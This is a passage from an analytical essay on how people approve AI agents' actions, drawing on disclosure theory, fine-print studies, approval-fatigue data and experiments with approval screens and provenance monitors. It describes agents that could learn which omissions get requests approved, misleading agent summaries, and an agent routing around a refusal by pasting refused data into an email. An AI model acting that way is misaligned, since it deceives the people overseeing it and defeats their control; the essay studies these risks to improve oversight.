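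An agent may also offer no proof for a safe action because it can't find one. Suppose this happens for 20% of safe actions, and no unsafe action has a proof. Of the 1,000 actions in the example, 180 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones would then have no proof. Each of these has about a 64% chance of being safe, so the reviewer is right to refuse them, but doing so blocks the 180 safe actions.

Limited space weakens the argument further. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one shown. If an approval screen shows three of ten results and all three are "holds", the approver learns nothing about the other seven from this inference.

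People also infer too little from silence, even in simple settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld more also expected receivers to be more trusting, and on average their expectations were accurate.

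People who approve an agent's requests may get little feedback on their decisions. Someone who approves an email to the auditor may never learn what the file contained, so they are unlikely to find out that a missing line was a warning. The agent could get much more feedback. If its developer trains it partly on whether people approve its requests, it could learn which omissions get requests approved, even if nobody intends it to.

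### Fixing the list in advance

The remedy is for the user or the organisation, rather than the agent, to list the required properties for each kind of action before the agent starts work. For an email to an outsider, the list might cover the recipient, subject, body and attachments. A program outside the agent then marks each item "holds", "does not hold" or "unknown". If the agent can't or won't prove something, the reviewer sees "unknown" instead of having to notice a missing line.

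Disclosure laws for companies that sell shares work in a similar way. Grossman's result implies that when buyers are rational and claims are free to make and check, such laws add little to a ban on lying, because sellers would reveal everything anyway. Jin and colleagues' findings weaken that argument, which relies on buyers assuming the worst about whatever sellers leave out.

The list of properties an agent must prove should depend on what an action does, not on which tool the agent uses. Otherwise an agent that can't prove the required properties for an email could instead share a folder with the auditor and have fewer properties to prove. The agent could still offer extra proofs, but the approval screen should show them separately from the required ones, because the agent will have picked favourable ones.

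A fixed list still covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and lengthening it makes safe actions more likely to fail a check. In the example with ten properties, requiring all ten lets through almost no unsafe actions, but nearly 16% of safe actions fail at least one check. A long list also brings back the problem of limited attention, because a reviewer who reads only three of ten lines is relying on whoever decided the order. The program should decide the order and put every "does not hold" and "unknown" at the top.

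## What unread contracts and prompts show about approval

People were agreeing to long lists of exact terms well before AI agents existed. Anyone who buys software online, for example, accepts a licence, usually with one click. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

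Bakos and colleagues were testing the idea of an informed minority. If a few buyers read the terms and avoid sellers whose terms are bad, sellers have a reason to offer everyone decent terms, and the other buyers don't need to read them. One or two readers in a thousand are probably too few for this to work. Since comparing sellers online takes almost no effort, they conclude that people are deterred by the effort of reading and understanding the terms, not of finding them.

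*A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) gives more detail from an earlier version of the study. Visitors opened the terms in 55 of 120,545 visits and spent a median of 29 seconds on them. At 240 words a minute, that is long enough to read about a twentieth of a typical licence of about 2,300 words.

### Making the terms easier to see or read

In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that making software licences harder to miss barely increased how many people read them. She compared sellers that only link to their licence with sellers that make buyers click "I agree" beside it. She followed 47,399 households across 81 sellers and counted anyone who had the licence open for at least a second as a reader. The "I agree" box raised readership by about 0.36 percentage points, or fewer than four extra readers per thousand shoppers.

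The few people who read a contract may not act on what they read. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), Marotta-Wurgler found that people who read the licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were. Sovern describes an experiment in which 543 people could join a fictitious social network whose terms signed over the user's child. All of them joined, including nine who raised concerns about the clause. Those nine may not have taken it seriously, which would be reasonable, since no court would enforce it.

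Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether simpler privacy notices work better. They randomly varied the notice's format in a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people have good reason to care about privacy. The recommended simplifications had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had.

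Some evidence is more encouraging. In a technical report for the UK government, the Behavioural Insights Team cites estimates that range from under 1% to roughly 20% for the share of people who open terms or privacy policies. It also cites research in which better presentation improved comprehension. An approval screen with three short lines is far easier to read than a licence, so more reviewers will probably read it. But putting a green tick beside each line or using a plainer sentence may not be enough to make reviewers look.

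### A false promise beside an accurate contract

A screen that shows an agent's explanation above a list of checked properties has a close parallel in a type of consumer fraud. A salesperson tells a customer something false, the written contract states the truth, and the customer signs without reading it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of what happens after the customer signs.

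One of their scenarios comes from a case the US Federal Trade Commission brought in 2015. William buys a car, and the salesperson offers him a payment plan with no fees. But the paperwork he signs includes a $2.99 fee for every payment, which will cost him several hundred dollars over five years. William would not have joined the plan if he had known about the fee.

In the first study, 57 members of the public and 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools considered William's situation. Among the public, 84% thought a court would probably make him pay, compared with 51% of the legally trained group. The public was more likely to think he had consented to the fee (62%, compared with 38%). Few people in either group thought it fair to make him pay.

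In the second study, 100 people said what they would do in the customer's place. Half read a version in which the contract included the fee, and half read one in which it didn't. The salesperson lied in both. The third study added a version with the fee in the contract and no lie, and used the car loan, a phone plan and a mortgage as scenarios. In the fourth, some people also learned that the law might let a customer out of a contract if the seller had deceived them.

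| Study | What happened | Would just accept the fee | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Lie, fee not in contract | 15% | 57% |
| Second | Lie, fee in contract | 73% | 10% |
| Third (range over three scenarios) | Lie, fee not in contract | 17–21% | 29–58% |
| Third | Lie, fee in contract | 44–66% | 6–32% |
| Third | No lie, fee in contract | 63–67% | 2–13% |
| Fourth | Lie, fee not in contract | 30% | 45% |
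| Fourth | Lie, fee in contract | 65% | 15% |
| Fourth | Lie, fee in contract, information about the law | 26% | 52% |

Most people gave up because of a sentence that nobody had read. The sentence also discouraged them from complaining to the company, although complaining doesn't require a legal case.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that the lie itself makes little difference once the fee is in the contract. This holds for people's judgements about whether the customer has to pay, but less so for what they said they would do. On a seven-point scale, people rated how bound the phone customer was at an average of 4.90 with a lie and 4.83 without one, compared with 2.14 when the fee wasn't in the contract. In the same scenario, 52% said they would have taken some action after a lie, compared with 25% without one, a large gap for groups of about 50. The gaps in the other two scenarios were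 small.

These were imagined situations, and people may overstate how readily they would complain. They are also partly right to be resigned. Becher, Feldman and Furth-Matzkin (2022) explain in *Toxic Promises* that a US customer who sues for fraud generally has to show that they relied "justifiably" on the seller's statement, and courts have often held that this reliance was not justified if the customer chose not to read the contract. In the case behind the mortgage scenario, a loan officer said that a penalty for early repayment lasted two years, but the contract set it at five. The court ruled against the borrowers because they could have read the contract.

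Becher and colleagues also explain that spoken promises are so effective because customers can't read or understand most contracts and instead rely on the salesperson, whom they tend to trust. Research on everyday dishonesty suggests that ordinary, law-abiding people also mislead others when social norms make it easy. This fits agents fairly well. An agent that calls a file of raw rows "the results" may not intend to deceive, but its message is still much easier to understand than the formal properties of its action.

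### How an accurate record can hurt the person who approved

Suppose the approval screen for report.csv shows the agent's message and, in smaller type below it, the line "Attachment contains nothing copied from individual invoice rows: does not hold." The reviewer reads the message, skips the line and approves. A week later, a supplier complains that the auditor has its prices. The log contains the exact action, the failed property, the reviewer's name and the time.

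Everything in the log is correct and counts against the reviewer. Without the line, most people would probably blame the agent or the company that built it, but the line lets them say that the reviewer had the facts and approved the transfer.

In five small studies of consumer contracts, Wilkinson-Ryan found that people thinking about how contracts get signed accept that nobody can read everything, and doubt that agreeing to unread terms means much. But once they hear that a term has harmed someone, they blame the person who didn't read it, however burdensome the reading would have been. She therefore disputes the common view that extra disclosures "can't hurt", since they may shift blame to the customer afterwards even if they didn't help the customer decide.

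If reviewers respond like the people in the fraud studies, many will blame themselves for the leak and not report it. The developer then won't learn that its agent's messages mislead people, and the next reviewer will get the same kind of message.

In the fraud studies, people felt just as bound when the false promise was in a written advertisement as when a salesperson had spoken it, so a lack of proof can't fully explain why they gave up. So logging the agent's message may help less than it seems, even though the reviewer could then prove that it was misleading. Telling people about the law worked better, raising the share who would take some kind of action from 38% to 68%. Even so, they thought the customer had consented to the fee more than people whose contract didn't mention it did. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers add that information has more impact in an experiment, where people have just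 read it, than it would in ordinary life. Ben-Shahar (2019), in *Fine Print Subservience*, admires their main finding but is puzzled that they suggest educating consumers at all, given how poorly disclosure works.

Becher and colleagues would put more of the burden on the seller. They propose that regulators monitor how firms train their sales staff, that firms be held responsible for what their staff promise, and that courts be slower to enforce clauses that disclaim those promises. The equivalent for agents would be to hold the provider responsible for what its agent tells the reviewer, regardless of what the properties listed below the message show. A simpler protection is to block one-click approval when a required property fails. The program could also hide the agent's message until the reviewer has dealt with the failed property.

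### When the same question keeps coming back

A buyer accepts a licence once, but someone using an AI agent may get many approval prompts in an hour. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task, such as reorganising the login code, can lead to dozens of prompts.

Phones and browsers have shown users requests for approval for years. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied the lists of permissions that Android phones showed before a user installed an app. These lists were much like contracts, since users had to accept all the permissions or do without the app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and 3% of the 308 people in the online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

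Most people stop for some kinds of browser warning. When Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million real warnings in 2013, they found that people continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. People continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate, which is meant to prove that the site is genuine, and 70% of Chrome's. Wang and colleagues give a much higher figure for certificate warnings, more than 90%. These warnings often appear on harmless sites that are badly set up, so ignoring one is often the right decision.

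The best evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, which also recorded when each command appeared. Testers refused about 17% of those that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is fatigue, but the testers themselves may also have differed. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through that many prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

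People also avoid prompts by approving many commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had rules that sound narrower but allow almost as much, such as one that allows any program written in Python. Repeated prompts had led these users to accept one very broad term in advance, and I doubt many of them had worked out everything it permits.

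### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's more recent figure is 97%. It describes the problem as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate is a useful measure of how often the prompts change anything, but it doesn't measure how carefully people read them.

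Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are bad, the working figure used earlier. Four invented reviewers show the difficulty.

| Reviewer | Good actions approved (of 990) | Bad actions approved (of 10) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches every bad action but is too suspicious | 930 | 0 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | 921 | 9 | 93% |
| Approves everything without looking | 990 | 10 | 100% |

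The second and third reviewers both approve 93% of requests, though the second stops all the harm and the third stops almost none. The perfect reviewer approves more than either. If only 1% of requests are bad, people who approve 93% must be refusing at least 60 good ones in every 1,000, so by this measure they are too strict. Real users may also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their mind about the task.

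Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. It also cites as evidence that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users therefore don't approve everything, but they may not be reading plans more carefully than prompts, because a plan has many parts and a user may reject a good one just to have part of it improved.

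The planted commands are much better evidence than a high overall approval rate, which could just mean that most requests were harmless. The researchers knew the planted commands should be blocked. Testers approved most of them, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose.

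### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

The evidence about contracts seems to favour explanations over guarantees that have to be read, since people who won't read precise terms can't benefit from seeing them. Other guarantees work without being read. In the travel example, the program that holds the family's money blocks any booking that would take spending above €2,000, even if the family never looks at the screen.

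Contract terms also differ from a user's specification in who writes them and why. The seller writes the licence, usually to limit what the buyer can claim, so a buyer who doesn't read it may be giving something up. A user's specification limits the agent, and it still protects a user who never looks at the results. This difference disappears if the agent's provider writes the specification. A default rule such as "the agent may contact any business partner" is precise and enforceable, but most users would accept it unread, and it may suit the provider better than the user.

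The idea of an informed minority, which fails for software licences, may work better for specifications. A company that uses one rule for all outgoing email can pay someone to study it, and everyone in the company benefits. That person can also change the rule, while a buyer who dislikes a licence can usually only go elsewhere. This doesn't work for individual actions, because no expert will have studied report.csv before the request to send it appears. If the rules don't settle whether to send it, only the reviewer can decide.

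That reviewer has a better reason to read than a software buyer. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that shoppers ignore licences because they expect little benefit from reading them. The terms are long, they rarely matter, and the buyer can't change them. The reviewer can immediately stop a particular action by refusing it. Reading 30 words takes about eight seconds, compared with nearly ten minutes for a typical licence. But fifty such screens take more than six minutes, and nearly all will concern harmless actions. So I expect people to read approval screens far more often than licences, but less often as requests pile up.

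### Showing only what people don't expect

If people will read only a few lines, someone has to choose which ones. Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, propose that companies highlight only the terms that are worse than customers expect. They call the customer's mistaken expectation "term optimism". An example is someone who buys home insurance wrongly believing that it covers floods.

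Under their proposal, a large company would have to survey its customers regularly about what they think the contract contains. If most customers expected a better term than the contract contains, the company could enforce the actual term only by putting it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first, and getting separate agreement to it. Terms that customers already expect would still be binding in the small print. The company couldn't put them in the box, because a crowded box would hide the terms that matter. The company would also have to test whether people who read the box understood it.

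The proposal treats mistakes as mostly harmless when they make people think a contract is worse than it is. In a 1989 survey of 1,484 adults, a small majority thought home insurance didn't cover damage from riots, although it did. They had a better policy than they believed, so correcting the mistake wouldn't have changed their decision to buy it. Insurers also have a reason to advertise coverage that customers don't know they have.

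Ayres and Schwartz tested the survey part with 242 people in New Haven, who were paid $5 to answer 25 questions about Facebook's terms. Most of them used Facebook and had never read the terms. Half could answer "I have no idea", and the other half had to make their best guess. Based on the second group's answers, 21 of the 25 terms needed no warning. Several of the other four were worse than most people expected. For instance, respondents were too optimistic about the privacy of "public" posts.

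Ayres and Schwartz compared the two groups and estimated that people who said they had no idea would have got 41% of the answers right if made to guess, which is better than chance. People who answered when they could have declined got 51% right.

The study shows that a company could find out which terms surprise people. As Ayres and Schwartz acknowledge, the sample was too small and unusual to show which of Facebook's terms surprise its users in general. More than half of the respondents had ties to Yale. The study also didn't test whether anyone would read the warning box. Ayres and Schwartz expect people to read it because a short box in a familiar format takes much less effort to read than a contract. That is plausible, but others expected similar benefits from simplified privacy notices.

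Under the same principle, an approval screen would omit every line that is the same for nearly all requests. For report.csv, the reviewer would see the request and a single warning about the invoice rows, while the approved recipient and small file size would be behind a link. A misleading agent could no longer fill the screen with true but irrelevant guarantees.

The hard part is working out what the reviewer expects. A developer could survey users about common requests and might learn, for example, that most don't realise permission to "share" a folder includes files added later. But a survey can't reveal what one user meant by "summary totals only". For that, the program has to turn the user's own instruction into a specification, and it could mistranslate it. A warning space that is almost always empty also encourages automation bias, so the program should use the same space to list anything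 it couldn't check.

### Always showing the amount and the payee

European payment law takes nearly the opposite approach for two facts, the amount and the payee. Since September 2019, EU rules have required banks to make the payer aware of both when the payer authorises a remote electronic payment, even if both are exactly what the payer expects. The bank must also produce an authorisation code that is valid only for that exact amount and payee.

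The code protects even payers who never read the screen. If someone approves €800 to a supplier and malicious software then changes the amount to €8,000, the bank rejects the payment. But if the software had changed the amount before the request appeared, the code would be valid for €8,000, and the payer would have to notice the wrong amount on the display.

These two facts are worth showing every time because they vary between payments and only the payer knows the right values. "Total under the limit: holds" looks the same on every request, but "€8,000" looks wrong to someone who owes €800. An agent's approval screen could also show the details that vary for other actions, such as the recipient and the attachment's contents for an email, or the number and location of the files for a deletion.

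An exact value is useful only if the reviewer has something to compare it with. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so even a careful reviewer may approve a payment to a fraudster's new account if the name and amount are right. The program can help by comparing the account number with past payments and telling the reviewer, "This account number differs from the one you paid last month."

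## Experiments on approval screens for AI agents

A warning that a supplier's account number has changed comes from a program's records, so it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. A few recent experiments have measured whether facts like this change what people approve. Hossain and colleagues, who devised the report.csv case, ran the experiment closest to a real approval screen, testing people on requests like that one.

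### Four screens for the same requests

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, acted as reviewers. Each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, each judged 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Six requests were harmless and six broke a restriction the user had stated. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing.

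The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact call, including arguments such as the recipient and the file. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around what would happen if the reviewer approved the action.

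For report.csv, the ledger shows the rule "summary totals only" at the top, with the file's history and the exact transfer side by side below it. A statement just above the buttons connects the two: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the auditor would receive it. Reviewers can open the log entries behind the statement. The ledger doesn't show whether the transfer breaks the rule. Hossain and colleagues left that judgment out because the log didn't include one either, and they wanted to measure the effect of arranging the facts separately from the effect of adding new ones.

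They report the counts and times below. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (leaning) follow from the counts.

| Screen | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
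| Ledger | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step. Reviewers also approved fewer good actions, so part of the drop came from greater wariness of all requests. But d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell good actions from bad ones, also rose, which didn't happen with the invented amber warning. A reviewer with the ledger group's d′ who approved 91.7% of good actions, as the short-description group did, would approve about 35% of bad ones. By this estimate, better discrimination explains about 20 percentage points of the 31-point drop in unsafe approvals, and wariness explains the rest.

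Volunteers also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger (82%) than with the short description (57%), and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The Brier score, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual results, fell from 0.210 to 0.143, where 0 is perfect and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. But volunteers found the log and the ledger much more demanding than the short description.

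Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people the facts, before the ledger was added. Showing the exact call alone prevented 14 of the 66 unsafe approvals. Language models may benefit even more from a trustworthy display. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that 15 models acting as approvers caught 98% of bad requests when trusted code wrote the description and 30% when the agent wrote it, although they also refused 16% of harmless near misses.

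The ledger didn't help with every kind of violation. When the violation resulted from a chain of dependencies across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better.

### If one request in a hundred is bad

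Half the requests in the experiment were bad. Suppose instead that 10 in 1,000 are bad, as assumed earlier, and that reviewers approve good and bad actions at the same rates as the volunteers did.

| Screen | Bad actions approved (of 10) | Good actions refused (of 990) | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 82.5 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact call | 4.3 | 99.0 | 6.5 hours |
| Full log | 3.3 | 123.8 | 10.7 hours |
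| Ledger | 2.4 | 140.3 | 9.2 hours |

With the ledger, people stop about three more bad actions than with the short description, but they wrongly refuse about 58 more good ones, or about 19 for each extra bad action stopped. In the experiment itself, they stopped 37 more bad actions and wrongly refused 7 more good ones.

The ledger also takes 4.7 hours longer, if the median times are typical. At €40 an hour, that is about €190, or roughly €60 for each extra bad action stopped, before counting the wrongful refusals. A company would pay this to prevent an €8,000 fraud, but not to keep an agent from buying the wrong brand of printer paper. The choice is easier for someone already using the full log, because switching to the ledger saves about an hour and a half and, in these figures, lets through slightly fewer bad actions.

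These estimates are probably optimistic. The volunteers saw a violation in half of the requests on average, so they had good reason to stay alert over 12 decisions. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying the share of bad requests in future studies.

### How much could be chance

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The fall from 32.5% with the log to 24.2% with the ledger is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. So compared with the log, the ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals, had no effect, or slightly increased them.

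A standard formula estimates how many decisions an experiment would need to detect a gap of this size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758] / (0.325 − 0.242)² ≈ 460

Here, n is the number of unsafe requests that people must judge per screen. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With 120 decisions on unsafe requests per screen, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting one. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but each volunteer made six of them, and a person who is careless once tends to be careless again. A conclusive test would therefore need at least 77 people per screen and probably well over 100.

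If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, collecting 460 decisions about unsafe requests would take 46,000 requests per screen. This helps explain why researchers use equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, even though that affects how alert people are. Anthropic's method of planting a single dangerous command in an ordinary session keeps unsafe requests rare, but it needs a separate person for every observation.

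The values of d′ are also uncertain. Those for the short description and the ledger differ by 0.52, with a margin of error of about 0.54 even if every decision is independent. d′ rose steadily across all four screens, so a real improvement is likely, but the evidence that reviewers approved fewer bad actions is stronger than the evidence that they got better at telling good from bad. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis plan in advance and describe their analyses as exploratory.

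### How the ledger knows where a file came from

The ledger's statement about report.csv depends on a monitor that tracks the origins of each file. When the agent writes a new file after reading some inputs, the monitor gives the file all the origins of those inputs:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent reads the invoices and a vendor's note and then writes report.csv, the file's origins include both, even if the agent renames the file or copies it several times. Like FORGE's labels, this can overstate the connection between a file and its origins, but it prevents sensitive origins from being dropped unnoticed.

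A legitimate file of totals has the same origins as a file of raw rows, so the monitor checks "summary totals only" using both the file's origins and how the agent derived it. The monitor returns "unknown" if the record of origins is incomplete.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers on 120 bad actions and 120 matching harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the bad actions (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among the harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the action itself and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. The 69 fell to 48 without the links between files, and to 51 when part of the agent's activity was missing from the record.

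The researchers showed the volunteers only correct ledger statements. In use, about 11% of violations would reach reviewers without a proper warning. If reviewers approved 78% of these, as the medical students did with dangerous medicines that their checker failed to flag, and 24% of the other violations, they would approve about 30% of bad actions overall. That is close to the 32.5% approved with the plain log, so the monitor's errors could cancel most of the ledger's advantage. Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which people see deliberately wrong summaries.

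The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. If it blocked everything it flagged or marked "unknown", it would let through 94% of the harmless actions and 6% of the bad ones, for a d′ of about 3.1, compared with 1.77 for people using the best screen. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different cases, but it suggests that asking a person to make a decision the monitor can already make may be a mistake. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions in runs with malicious content, one agent's harmful effects fell from 52 in 120 runs to 6, and another's fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the "unknown" cases instead, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

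Both agents used small models with about 8 billion parameters, much weaker than current ones. A stronger agent under an attacker's influence might find routes that the monitor doesn't record.

### Judging an agent's finished work

Other researchers have tested ways to show people what an agent did after it finished. Participants in these experiments don't approve actions, but they still have to find errors in the agent's work, and some of the displays resemble the two kinds of approval screen.

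*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of Magentic-UI, the agent that asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the ordinary display, a long trace of the agent's steps with text and screenshots. One task was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

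The second study compared three summaries of a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a prose account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made. People correctly judged 15 of 23 wrong answers with the checklist, 12 of 23 with the prose and 9 of 23 with the flowchart. This is only weak evidence that a checklist works better than a prose account. Each format came with its own three questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier, and people with the checklist took about two minutes longer per question. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

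For the third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full trace and recruited 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
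| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy was slightly higher with the new one because they rejected no right answers, compared with two with the old one. The new display helped people find errors faster but made them more confident when they missed one, which is a bad combination for someone about to approve a payment. The samples were small, and the gain in speed could be due to chance.

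Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green mark even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. The new display looked like a list of checked properties but was only as reliable as the agent's account of its work. A real checker would have prevented some of those false marks, but the Magentic-UI studies can't show whether people would then have made better decisions.

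*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that shows users the evidence for an agent's answer instead of a summary. It picks out the web pages the answer relied on and opens them as interactive pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in nearby Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and get the right result.

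Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that had source links. Both displays included a full log. When people submitted a correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. They also reported less effort with HANSEL. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.82 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it, much more than their accuracy did.

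HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages. In a test on 96 tasks, it found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it chose were relevant. A missing page can hide an error, but Zhang and colleagues point out that if the list were empty, the user would know to check the answer. For example, one agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory, so HANSEL would have had no pages to show.

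*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports similar results from 16 people who used a new display for a spreadsheet agent. The participants found it much more helpful than the old one and detected slightly more problems (2.12 per session versus 1.75), but their success rates were nearly the same (53% and 50%). These studies are all too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but they show that people can work faster, or feel better supported, without becoming noticeably more accurate.

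### When users write the rules

A formal guarantee starts from a rule, which the user may have to write. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested simple rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's requests, and the other seven, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond them.

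One group approved each action individually. Another saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, and the system then enforced those rules.

People who decided whether to approve each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% for people who set rules. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points.

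The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to an approval prompt. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action individually and 46% in the group that saw the language model's referrals. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so automatically. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

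Approving some of the excessive actions may not have been a mistake. For example, 88% of the participants who approved each action individually let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules, so the groups may have differed slightly. Still, the result is a warning for any system that relies on specifications written by users, because even if a checker enforces every rule perfectly, a rule set to "ask" leaves the user as dependent on the approval screen as before.

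### Approval outside experiments

People in these experiments knew they were supposed to find errors. In ordinary work, many people don't look closely at what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavier users may both approve more casually and encounter more problems.

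Some people never see an approval screen because they have turned it off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reported incidents, and in 80 of these the user had let all actions run automatically. A better screen would help those people only if it interrupted them rarely enough that they left it on.

The experiments also end when the reviewer answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respond to a refusal by finding another way to reach the same goal. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean "don't use my password for this at all", but the refusal covers only that file. After a refusal involving report.csv, an agent might paste the rows into the email instead. If the unsafe approval rate is calculated from single requests, the first refusal counts as a success and the leak that follows is left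 out.

### The nearest comparisons of guarantees with explanations

These studies are more a test of checked facts than of formal guarantees. The ledger records that report.csv came from invoice rows, but the reviewer still has to decide whether that breaks a rule. Hossain and colleagues state that their definitions are not a formal guarantee when tools are unfamiliar, side effects go unobserved or the policy is ambiguous. None of their four screens showed the agent's argument for its action. No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers given a formal guarantee about an agent's action with reviewers given the agent's explanation of it.

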